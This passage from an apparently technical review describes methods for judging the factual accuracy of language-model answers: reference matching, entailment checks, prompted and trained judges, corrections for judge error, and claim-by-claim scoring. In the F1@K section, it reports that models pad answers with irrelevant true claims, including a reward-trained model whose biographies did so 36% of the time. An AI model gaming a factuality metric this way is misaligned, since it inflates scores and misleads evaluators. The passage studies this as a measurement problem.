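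Answers that are lists need more flexible matching. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge that compared answers with a reference list agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items (a kappa of 0.793), more often than a ROUGE cut-off did. Word overlap is of little use for judging answers to open-ended questions. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) tested four models on 11,515 questions from Reddit, and all four had BLEU scores below 1% for sequences of up to four words.

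### Outdated references

An outdated reference answer is worse than a missing one because models also get credit for the old answer. For example, a test from 2023 gives China as the most populous country instead of India.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for outdated reference answers in five popular tests. They selected the questions whose answers can change and used a program to search online for the current answer to each. By July 2025, the reference differed from the answer found online for 37% of these questions in TruthfulQA, 24% in a set of Google queries and 64% in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions, so the share of each whole test is smaller.

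GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the test, compared with 8% to 14% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures may exaggerate the difference between the models, because GPT-4o mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so its own answers may match them more often. In a manual check of 105 questions, about 90% of the retrieved answers were accurate, so some of the references that look outdated are probably still correct.

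*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 1,913 claims a label that holds at a stated time, so later users can tell which labels to check again.

### Testing whether a source supports a text

Summaries rarely have one accepted form, but they can be checked against their source. An entailment model estimates the probability that the source entails the summary, so it tests whether the summary is faithful to the source, not whether it is true. Word overlap is a poor substitute because a summary can be wrong even when the source supports nearly every word of it. In one example, an article reports that the activist Phyllis Schlafly died aged 92, but an otherwise supported summary gives her age as 87.

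*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 such measures on 11 sets of human-labelled texts covering summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases. The table gives average AUROCs for seven of the measures on the nine sets that allowed a fair comparison. The overlap and similarity measures used the source as the reference.

| Measure | How it compares the text with the source | AUROC |
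|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | Counts shared words | 0.638 |
| BLEURT | Learned similarity | 0.714 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of tokens in context | 0.714 |
| BARTScore | Likelihood of the text under a model called BART | 0.722 |
| Q² | Generates questions from the text, answers them from the source and compares the answers | 0.807 |
| SummaC | Finds the source sentence that best supports each sentence, then averages | 0.814 |
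| T5 entailment model | Checks the whole text at once | 0.815 |

The likelihood measure did about as well as measures of general similarity and clearly worse than the three methods that test for support. Averaging those three raised the AUROC to 0.860, so they made partly different mistakes. All three did worse when the source was longer than about 200 tokens. Honovich and colleagues also found errors in the human labels for 35 of 80 cases that all three methods had got wrong, compared with 10 of 100 cases chosen at random.

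Newer methods have since outperformed these. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested fact-checkers on more recent texts, most of them written by large language models. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims, on which guessing would score 50%. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model from Honovich and colleagues scored 61.0%, SummaC scored 67.9%, and GPT-4 scored 75.3% with a simple prompt. The paper's own model, also called MiniCheck, scored 74.7% with under a billion parameters and cost less than 1/400 as much to run as GPT-4. It was trained on examples that required combining facts from several sentences.

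Prompted models later outperformed specially trained ones. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 general models with a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on examples from 14 datasets. OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, had the highest macro-F1, 88.7. MiniCheck scored 81.2 and had the most difficulty with claims that needed several steps of reasoning. By 2026, studies mainly prompted general models without special training, according to *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026).

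The ranking depends on the quality of the labels. Seo and colleagues found that about 16% of their examples were mislabelled or ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models tested without worked examples. They checked only examples where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any errors that all four models shared with the original raters.

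Newer measures don't always agree closely with people. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), the best entailment score had a rank correlation of 0.30 with human ratings of 51 clinical trial summaries, and the correlation was weakest for unsupported claims. RAGAS is a popular tool that uses a language model to check an answer against retrieved documents. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), its scores for 50 answers had a correlation above 0.77 with those of two experts, compared with 0.96 between the experts themselves.

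RAGAS did worse in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which used it to find answers with at least one unsupported claim. It flagged all 20 answers, including five that the author had judged clean, so it matched the human label on 15. It counted advice, simple arithmetic and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

Human raters can also be more lenient than the definition they are meant to follow. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if every sentence has support, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in *Averaging Bias* that raters often seem to accept one that is mostly right. They had five models check each sentence in four sets of labelled summaries. In two sets, the human labels correlated better with the average of the sentence verdicts than with the strict rule, whichever model did the checking. In the other two sets, this was true for three of the five models.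 They then reviewed sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had accepted, and confirmed 50% to 89% of these as errors, depending on the set. A measure that misses one false sentence in an otherwise accurate summary can therefore match human labels better than a measure that detects it.

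## Trained and prompted judges

A similarity formula often misses that two differently worded answers agree, or that two similarly worded ones conflict. A judge can account for this because it processes the question and the answer together. Some researchers train a judge on answers that people have marked, while others use a prompted judge, which is a general model given written instructions and no special training.

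### GPT-judge

Lin and colleagues made GPT-judge as a cheap substitute for human raters on TruthfulQA. They fine-tuned, or further trained, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters on examples that each had a question, an answer and a label of true or false. About 6,900 examples used the test's own reference answers, and about 15,500 used answers that came from the models in the study and were labelled by human raters. The score for a new answer is the probability that GPT-judge gives to the token "yes" when asked whether the answer is true. This works like P(True), except that GPT-judge was trained on human verdicts.

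Lin and colleagues estimated how well the judge would do on an unfamiliar kind of model by leaving one model family out of the training and testing the judge on that family's answers. The table compares the judge's agreement with the human labels to that of a baseline that gives every answer the more common label.

| Source of the answers | More common label | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, standard prompt | 79.6% | 96.2% |
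| Largest GPT-3, "harmful" prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| Largest GPT-3, long answers | 64.3% | 79.8% |
| Smallest GPT-Neo | 56.4% | 83.1% |
| UnifiedQA, four sizes | 50–58% | 87–91% |
| Human participant | 94.0% | 89.5% |

If GPT-judge judged about the same share of answers true as the raters did, 96.2% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.88, and 79.8% agreement to about 0.56. On the human participant's answers, GPT-judge did worse than a rule that calls every answer true, because it rejected some true answers, as BLEURT did.

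GPT-judge was least reliable on long and qualified answers. One answer named the Loch Ness Monster as the largest animal in the lake, then called that a joke and gave the Atlantic salmon instead. Another explained that the harm from swallowing powdered glass depends on the size of the particles. GPT-judge wrongly marked both false. Lin and colleagues point out that its training set had few multi-sentence answers. Such answers are also harder to mark because they may mention a false claim and then withdraw or limit it.

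The researchers validated GPT-judge on a model family left out of its training data, but they didn't leave out any questions, so it had already trained on true and false answers to every question in its test. It could learn that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack without learning to check medical claims in general, so its accuracy applies only to TruthfulQA's own questions. Researchers have since trained open models on the same labels, including the Gemma 2 9B judge in the five-language study by Calvo Figueras and colleagues, which has the same limitation.

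### Knowing the answer and comparing meanings

A prompted judge gets the question, the answer, some marking rules and often a reference answer. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a typical method from the checking tool RAGAS. The tool prompts the judge twice, with the texts in a different order each time, to reduce the effect of their position. Each time, the judge gives 0 for no match with the reference, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact one. The tool divides both marks by four and averages them, so marks of 4 and 2 give 0.75.

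*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) gives its judge rules for borderline cases. The judge should accept an answer that is correct but vaguer than the reference, and reject one that leaves out what the question asked for. It may overrule the reference from its own knowledge, but only sparingly.

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two texts mean the same, but without one it has to work out the right answer itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference helps, using 1,200 answers to questions about maths, reasoning and finance. Three analysts marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear majority. They compared judges that had no reference, a reference the judge had written itself, or one written by a person. The table gives agreement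 with the analysts, corrected for chance. The last three columns cover only the questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly.

| Judge | None | Own | Human | None, judge wrong | Own, judge wrong | Human, judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
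| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

A model that can't answer a question is poor at grading other models' answers to it, and giving it a reference answer it wrote itself hardly helps. This is a particular problem when a weaker model grades a stronger one, because the weaker model is likely to get wrong the questions on which the two differ. The analysts could also see the human-written references, which probably explains part of the high agreement in the "Human" columns.

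A reference answer is useful only if it is correct. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers in MT-Bench, a popular chatbot test. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of an ordinary triangle as zero.

Judges also don't always follow the reference they are given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark by the reference provided. For example, in a question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with someone who was not a footballer. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the substitute was an answer the judge already treated as correct. The judges could therefore follow the instructions, but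 they gave more weight to what they had learned.

A judge that overrules a mistaken reference may reach a verdict closer to the truth, but one that overrules a reference newer than its training data rejects an up-to-date answer. This problem is smaller in at least some later models. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, and a version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering lost far less than the version that doesn't.

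References are much less useful for judging summaries. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a correct reference summary didn't help a judge that lacked the article (balanced accuracy was 0.552, against 0.565 with neither text). When the judge did have the article, adding the reference removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. On a collection of human-labelled claims, access to the source raised balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795 for three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. Supplying the source is therefore a cheaper way to improve such a check than buying a better judge.

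### Refusals

A judge that can only choose between true and false has no suitable label for "I don't know". Suppose a model answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. It is truthful on 80% of the questions by TruthfulQA's rule, correct on 50%, and correct on 71% of those it attempted. The judge for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, labels each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so a reader can calculate all three figures.

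How a study counts refusals can change its conclusion. Feng and colleagues tested whether exact-match labels lead researchers to pick a worse way of assigning confidence to answers. On a set of new questions, the loss was 0.017 on the Brier scale when they left out refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. When they counted the 32 refusals as failures, the loss was 0.051 and its interval excluded zero.

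Judges also sometimes decline to score an answer. Feng and colleagues found that 79% to 89% of the answers that earlier judges marked "cannot judge" were correct, so excluding them can make a model look worse. With the usual judge prompts, GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of answers.

### Agreement with people on short answers

Current judges agree with people almost perfectly when both compare a short answer with the same reference. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people checked 400 answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had judged, half of which it had marked correct. The judge's kappa was 0.97 with the first person and 0.93 with the second, and the kappa between the two people was 0.95. Because the labels were evenly split, a kappa of 0.97 means the judge and the first person disagreed on about six of the 400 answers. Agreement was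 highest on maths. The judge did no better or worse on Gemini's own answers than on GPT-4o's.

Other studies report somewhat lower figures. The judge in *The Curious Case* agreed with human judgements on about 92% of short answers and 94% of claims in long ones, but the comparison used only 50 sets of questions. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that came with official answers.

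| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers (a kappa of about 0.74), while two raters had a kappa of 0.88 with each other. Nearly all the judge's errors came from being too strict, as it tended to reject correct answers that were less specific than the official one. The judge in *ListQA* was also slightly stricter than people, although its scores for whole lists correlated with theirs at 0.965.

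All these raters worked from the references, so the figures measure only how well a judge applies a reference. Feng and colleagues' raters looked up the facts instead, and judges with references were mostly too strict when compared with their labels (see the previous section). These raters also agreed less with one another (a kappa of 0.74), partly because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which automatic graders had disagreed. A kappa of 0.97, while realistic for matching a reference, is therefore much too high to expect for checking facts.

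Judges without references make the opposite mistake and can be too generous. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) found this across three languages. Newer models still make many errors when they judge without references. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-6-sol only a question and a response, and asked whether the response contradicted known facts. On responses from ChatGPT and Llama in which people had marked the errors, the model missed 17% of those with a contradiction and flagged 48% of those with no factual error marked, for a balanced accuracy of 67%. Its balanced accuracy was 80% on another set, where GPT-4o had inserted a single error into each false response. Some of the false alarms may be real errors that the annotators overlooked, but the result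 is still far from the near-perfect agreement on short answers with references. Searching for evidence can help, and the next section covers judges that do this for long texts.

### The near-zero correlations of 2023

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?* (Fu, Laskar and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict all this. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2 rated how faithful news summaries were to their articles, on a scale from 1 to 5. The human labels came from FRANK, a collection of 2,250 judgements on summaries by nine systems. The correlation with the overall human score was 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and −0.09 for PaLM-2. A second method, in which the model wrote a question about the summary, answered it from the article and compared the two answers, did no better, with correlations between −0.04 and 0 for all three models.

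The task was harder than matching a short answer because a judge has to check every detail of a summary against a whole article, and one wrong pronoun can make the summary unfaithful. The prompt contained a single example and told the model to give a number without any explanation, so the model couldn't work through the claims before answering.

Fu and colleagues also used a much stricter statistic, partial correlation, which removes differences between summarising systems and between datasets. Suppose one system's summaries are faithful 90% of the time and another's 30%, and a judge gives every summary from the first a 5 and every summary from the second a 2. The judge's scores would have an ordinary correlation of 0.61 with the human labels but a partial correlation of zero, because they don't distinguish faithful from unfaithful summaries by the same system. Partial correlation is the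 right statistic for deciding whether to trust a single summary, but it isn't comparable with a kappa calculated on answers from several systems.

GPT-4's ability explains only part of the result, because it did well above chance in the MiniCheck study described earlier, where it gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether a source supported a claim. Some of the 2023 figures are also hard to interpret. GPT-3.5's ratings had rank correlations between −0.27 and 0.37 with particular types of error but almost no correlation with the overall score. The 2023 study is good evidence against asking for a bare 1-to-5 rating of a summary, but weak evidence about judges in general. Summaries are still harder to judge than short answers, since the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested in 2026 were wrong on about a fifth of claims even with the source.

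### Decision models

Most judges write their verdict as text. A decision model instead chooses from a fixed list of verdicts and returns a probability for each, which makes it much cheaper and faster. Liu and colleagues tested five such models, including TypeSafe AI's jev, Perplexity's pplx-decider and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, against gpt-6-sol, which writes its verdicts. The 9,852 test items covered five kinds of error. The labels came mostly from human annotation, although some datasets contained errors that researchers had inserted.

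| Kind of error | Best decision model | Balanced accuracy | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | pplx-decider | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Invented or unverifiable claim | gpt-6-luna | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Not supported by the source | pplx-decider | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | pplx-decider | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Breaks an instruction | pplx-decider | 71.1% | 78.9% |

The whole test cost $0.21 with pplx-decider and $30.80 with gpt-6-sol. The cheaper model did about as well on unsupported claims but worse on errors that take several steps of reasoning, or checking a list of instructions, to detect.

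Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. On unsupported claims, for example, pplx-decider missed 31.5% of the bad responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the good ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. About 35% of the responses in that dataset were bad, so at these error rates pplx-decider would flag 26% of all responses and gpt-6-sol would flag 52%. Gpt-6-sol is the better choice for catching as many errors as possible, and pplx-decider for keeping false alarms low.

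The probabilities help only moderately in spotting wrong verdicts. The five decision models' confidence separated correct verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73, and most of the models were mildly overconfident. The written estimates from gpt-6-sol were worse in this respect, as it stated at least 90% confidence in 69% of its wrong verdicts.

Liu and colleagues also passed the best decision model's least confident cases to the next best model, and so on. This cascade reached 82.2% on factual contradictions and 84.6% on both invented and unsupported claims, for 1% to 3% of what gpt-6-sol cost. They chose how many cases to pass on using the test results, but choosing on separate items lowered the scores by at most about half a point. The cascade barely improved results on self-contradictions and broken instructions.

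Adding a second judge helps less when both make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared jev with three ordinary language models on grading against fixed criteria. In 82 of the 84 cases where one version of jev was confidently wrong, the median verdict of the three language models was the same wrong answer. One possible cause, discussed in a later section, is a shared preference for text to which language models assign high probability.

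### Correcting a reported rate for the judge's errors

A researcher who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the rate it reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for diagnostic tests. Let θ be the real share of true answers, *q*₁ the share of true answers that the judge passes (its sensitivity) and *q*₀ the share of false answers that it rejects (its specificity). The share it passes overall is

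$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

and solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of true answers and rejects 70% of false ones. It passes 600 of a model's 1,000 answers. The corrected rate of true answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. The judge passed 450 of the 500 true answers and 150 of the 500 false ones, so the reported 60% was ten percentage points too high.

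This judge overstates real rates below 75% and understates those above it. A model with a real rate of 90% would score 84%, and one with a real rate of 50% would score 60%, so a real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. In general, the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0.6 here. Progress on a benchmark can therefore look slower than it is, even if the judge never changes.

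The table above shows that the legal study's judge passed 61.2 of every 72.0 correct answers (85%) and rejected 27.1 of every 28.0 incorrect ones (97%). If it passed 50% of another model's answers and its error rates stayed the same, the corrected rate would be about 57%.

To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of the answers it has marked, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. In the example, a simple interval around the reported 60% runs from about 57% to 63% and does not contain the real rate. If the error rates come from 100 true and 100 false answers labelled by people, the corrected interval is about 50% plus or minus 10 points. Having people label 200 random answers from the model would give plus or minus 7 points without any judge, so this judge isn't worth using for a single model.

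With a more accurate judge, correction can beat human ratings alone. If θ is 50%, both error rates are equal and the judge can mark an unlimited number of answers, this happens once the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested on people's preferences between chatbots met their condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier test. The correction removed most of the bias in the chatbot scores, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

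*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the corrected rate becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small, as it is with a weak judge. If a judge passes 55% of true answers and rejects 55% of false ones, the denominator is 0.1, and a one-point change in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a judge found no faults in a batch of customer transactions where people confirmed 23, and no correction can recover errors from a judge that never reports any.

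The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the new answers as for the sample that people marked. It still works if the share of true answers changes, but not if the kind of answer does. GPT-judge matched people on 96% of one model's ordinary answers and 80% of its long ones, and GPT-4o was much worse at judging answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. *Bias and Uncertainty* points out that reusing one set of human labels for many models spreads the cost, but this works only if the judge's error rates are the same for all those models. PPI++ avoids that assumption but costs more, because it needs new human labels for every model.

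## Checking long answers claim by claim

A single true-or-false label suits an answer like "George Eliot", but a paragraph usually mixes true and false claims. If the whole paragraph gets one label, a single wrong date either makes it all count as false or goes unrecorded. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that Wikipedia supported only some of the facts in 40% of the sentences.

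A single likelihood for the whole text has the same problem. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) shows a biography of Madonna with the right birthplace but the wrong number of awards. As in shorter answers, averaging can hide the model's doubt about a detail like the number of awards.

### From a paragraph to a score

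Most methods follow the steps that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes. A language model splits each sentence into short claims, and a program searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each one. A judge then marks each claim as supported or not, and the score is the share of claims marked as supported. Many methods also rewrite the claims so that each makes sense alone.

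Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and medicine, and died in 1934."

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in medicine | Not supported (her second prize was in chemistry) |
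| Marie Curie died in 1934 | Supported |

The answer scores 80%. A model that wrote only "Marie Curie was a scientist" would score 100%, although it tells the reader almost nothing. Later methods therefore add a measure of coverage. If an answer has *T* claims, *S* of them supported, and a full answer should have *K* supported claims, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

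With *K* set to 5, the longer answer wins, but so does padding:

| Answer | Supported claims | Supported share | Coverage | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer above | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Marie Curie was a scientist" | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| The answer above plus five true claims about Warsaw | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Models do pad their answers in practice. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that removing irrelevant claims lowered the supported share by 4 to 15 percentage points for every model they tested that gave long answers. One of these models was trained with a reward for supported claims, and 36% of its biographies included true claims that were irrelevant to the request.

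Coverage of this kind also counts all claims equally, however important they are. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the succession but not how she became queen.

The value of *K* can change a ranking too. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets *K* to the median number of claims in all the models' answers, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. On a set of mostly short questions, where *K* was 4, GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku (74.7% against 72.7%) but a lower F1@K, because it averaged 3.4 claims per answer and Haiku averaged 5.5.

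The way a method splits an answer into claims also affects the score. One method split a single statement about a museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", so one fact counted four times. Splitting can also lose the connection between claims. A source may confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that he had a reputation as a great martial artist, without confirming that the win "solidified" the reputation.

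### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

In 2022, Nayeon Lee and colleagues measured accuracy indirectly, for example by checking whether the names in a model's text appeared in an article on the topic. But a sentence can be false even if every name in it appears in the article, so later methods check each claim.

For FActScore, Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, for biographies of 183 people. Biographies suit claim-by-claim checking because they consist mainly of names, dates and events. Freelance fact-checkers compared each claim with English Wikipedia. In 10% of the data, two fact-checkers labelled the same claims, and they agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. If both used each label as often as it appeared overall, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73.

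The researchers then automated the labelling. One version gave ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia and asked whether each claim was true. Another used a small Llama model in the same way, but accepted a claim only if a second model, which draws on the source text, also assigned its words a high probability. The table gives the average share of supported claims, excluding refusals.

| Who labelled the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
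|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Llama with Wikipedia and likelihood | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

Min and colleagues report an error below 2 points, but only when the better version is chosen for each system. The first version scored ChatGPT almost 7 points too high, and the second scored PerplexityAI 10 points too low. Someone testing a new system without human labels wouldn't know which version was more accurate. The researchers recommend trying both and reporting how closely their scores correlate.

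The ChatGPT version was better at finding individual unsupported claims for all three systems, even where its totals were worse. Most of its mistakes came from accepting unsupported claims, so they added up. The Llama version made more mistakes, but for two of the systems they largely cancelled out.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites vague references, drops claims it classifies as irrelevant and searches Google to check the rest. Song and colleagues point out that SAFE's developers applied it to 38 topics but had evaluated it only on FActScore's biographies. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's splitting steps on five texts, it dropped 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the dropped claims were relevant.

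Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only claims that can be checked against evidence, so it leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. It uses the surrounding sentences when extracting a claim, which removes the need for a separate rewriting step. Three raters compared its claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the trivial claims the raters disliked.

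For the marking step, three people judged 320 claims against Google results. All three judged 50 of those claims and agreed on 82% of them, with a Fleiss kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.73. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for the task reached an F1 of 0.84 against the human labels. The people and the model saw the same search results, so these figures measure how consistently they read the evidence, not whether the search found the right evidence.

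### Newer pipelines and expert checks

These methods are expensive to run. Checking 400 of GPT-4o's answers with the prompted version of VeriScore cost $1,038. *VeriFastScore* (2025) uses one model to extract and check all the claims together. FaStFact, as described in *ElementCheck* (2026), skips the evidence search for claims the model is already confident about. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and reuses the evidence it has found. Its test also penalises checkers for omitting claims or adding surplus ones, errors that a test of the labels alone would miss.

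*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces Claimify, which splits answers into claims and identifies sentences that remain ambiguous even in context. The original text entailed 99% of the claims Claimify extracted.

Small changes to a scoring pipeline can affect scores more than differences between models do. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to compare five methods of training a model to be more factual. The source of evidence, the value of *K* and the judge each changed the results more than any training method did.

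Research reports are much harder to check than biographies, even for experts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written reports on topics in their own fields. The claims included 143 with known answers, and the researchers had inserted an error into 120 of these. The experts judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so they misjudged at least 33 of the altered claims.

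The experts then reviewed an AI checker's verdicts and reasons, and revised their own labels if the checker had the better evidence. After three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, the experts' accuracy was 90.9%. In the first round, the checker was right and the expert wrong on 28.0% of the test claims, and the experts accepted the correction in 80% of these cases. The expert was right and the checker wrong on another 16.1%, and the experts kept their verdict in 83% of those.

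Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also tested automatic checkers on 621 claims from these reports. With GPT-4.1, SAFE matched the final labels on 55.9% of claims and VeriScore on 52.5%. About 60% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have matched more labels. Both checkers rely on short search extracts and tended to reject claims that no extract stated directly. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported claims.

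The researchers' checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. It reached 83.4% with the same model, at $1.16 per claim. This lead is probably too large, because in two of the three rounds the experts had revised the labels after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments. On an older set of scientific claims, it still matched 84.6% of the independent labels.

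### The probability of a single claim

Looking up evidence for every claim is slow, so researchers have also tried to score claims by likelihood. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that a score for the whole text is often too coarse, while a single token is too small to carry meaning. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4 split a text into claims, then matched each claim's words to the original text to find the words' probabilities. For one model, Vicuna 13B, they could not match about 5% of the claims, because GPT-4 had either declined to respond or used words not in the original text.

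A word's low probability can reflect the model's uncertainty about the fact, the wording, or what to mention next. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error, and claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is meant to isolate it. At each word, the method takes the model's ten most likely words. An entailment model then checks whether replacing the chosen word with each alternative would keep the text's meaning, contradict the original, or make an unrelated claim.

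$$\text{CCP} = \frac{p(\text{same meaning})}{p(\text{same meaning}) + p(\text{contradiction})}$$

Suppose a model writes "After university she became a doctor". The table shows two ways it could have divided its probability at the last word.

| Possible word | Effect on the claim | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Chosen word | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| physician | Same meaning | 0.2 | 0.2 |
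| lawyer | Contradiction | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| mother | Unrelated claim | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **CCP** | | **0.86** | **0.67** |

The likelihood of "doctor" is 0.4 in both cases, but CCP is lower in the second because more of the probability is on a different profession. To score a claim, the method multiplies the CCP values of its words, leaving out function words such as "the". Computing CCP added 3% to 8% to the time needed to write the biographies and score them by plain likelihood.

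Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of famous people. Two people checked each of 100 claims by Vicuna 13B against Wikipedia, and a claim counted as supported only if both agreed. The table also shows results on the same model's claims when FActScore's automatic checker labels them.

| Score | AUROC, human labels | AUROC, FActScore labels |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.69 | 0.65 |
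| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Total probability | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| FActScore's checker | 0.72 | – |

CCP scored 0.06 higher on AUROC than the checker that could consult Wikipedia, but this is weak evidence that it can replace such a checker. The sample is small and most of the claims were true, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The checker also gives only a yes or no, which puts it at a disadvantage against a continuous score on AUROC.

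CCP's advantage over the other likelihood scores is better established. It had the highest AUROC for all four models tested in English with FActScore labels, though the values were modest, from 0.58 to 0.71. With human labels in other languages, it was clearly ahead for a Russian model (0.68, against 0.63 for the next best score) and an Arabic one (0.66 against 0.61). On 1,603 Chinese claims, CCP scored 0.64, almost the same as P(True) at 0.63. Like the other likelihood scores, CCP can't detect a false claim that the model makes confidently.

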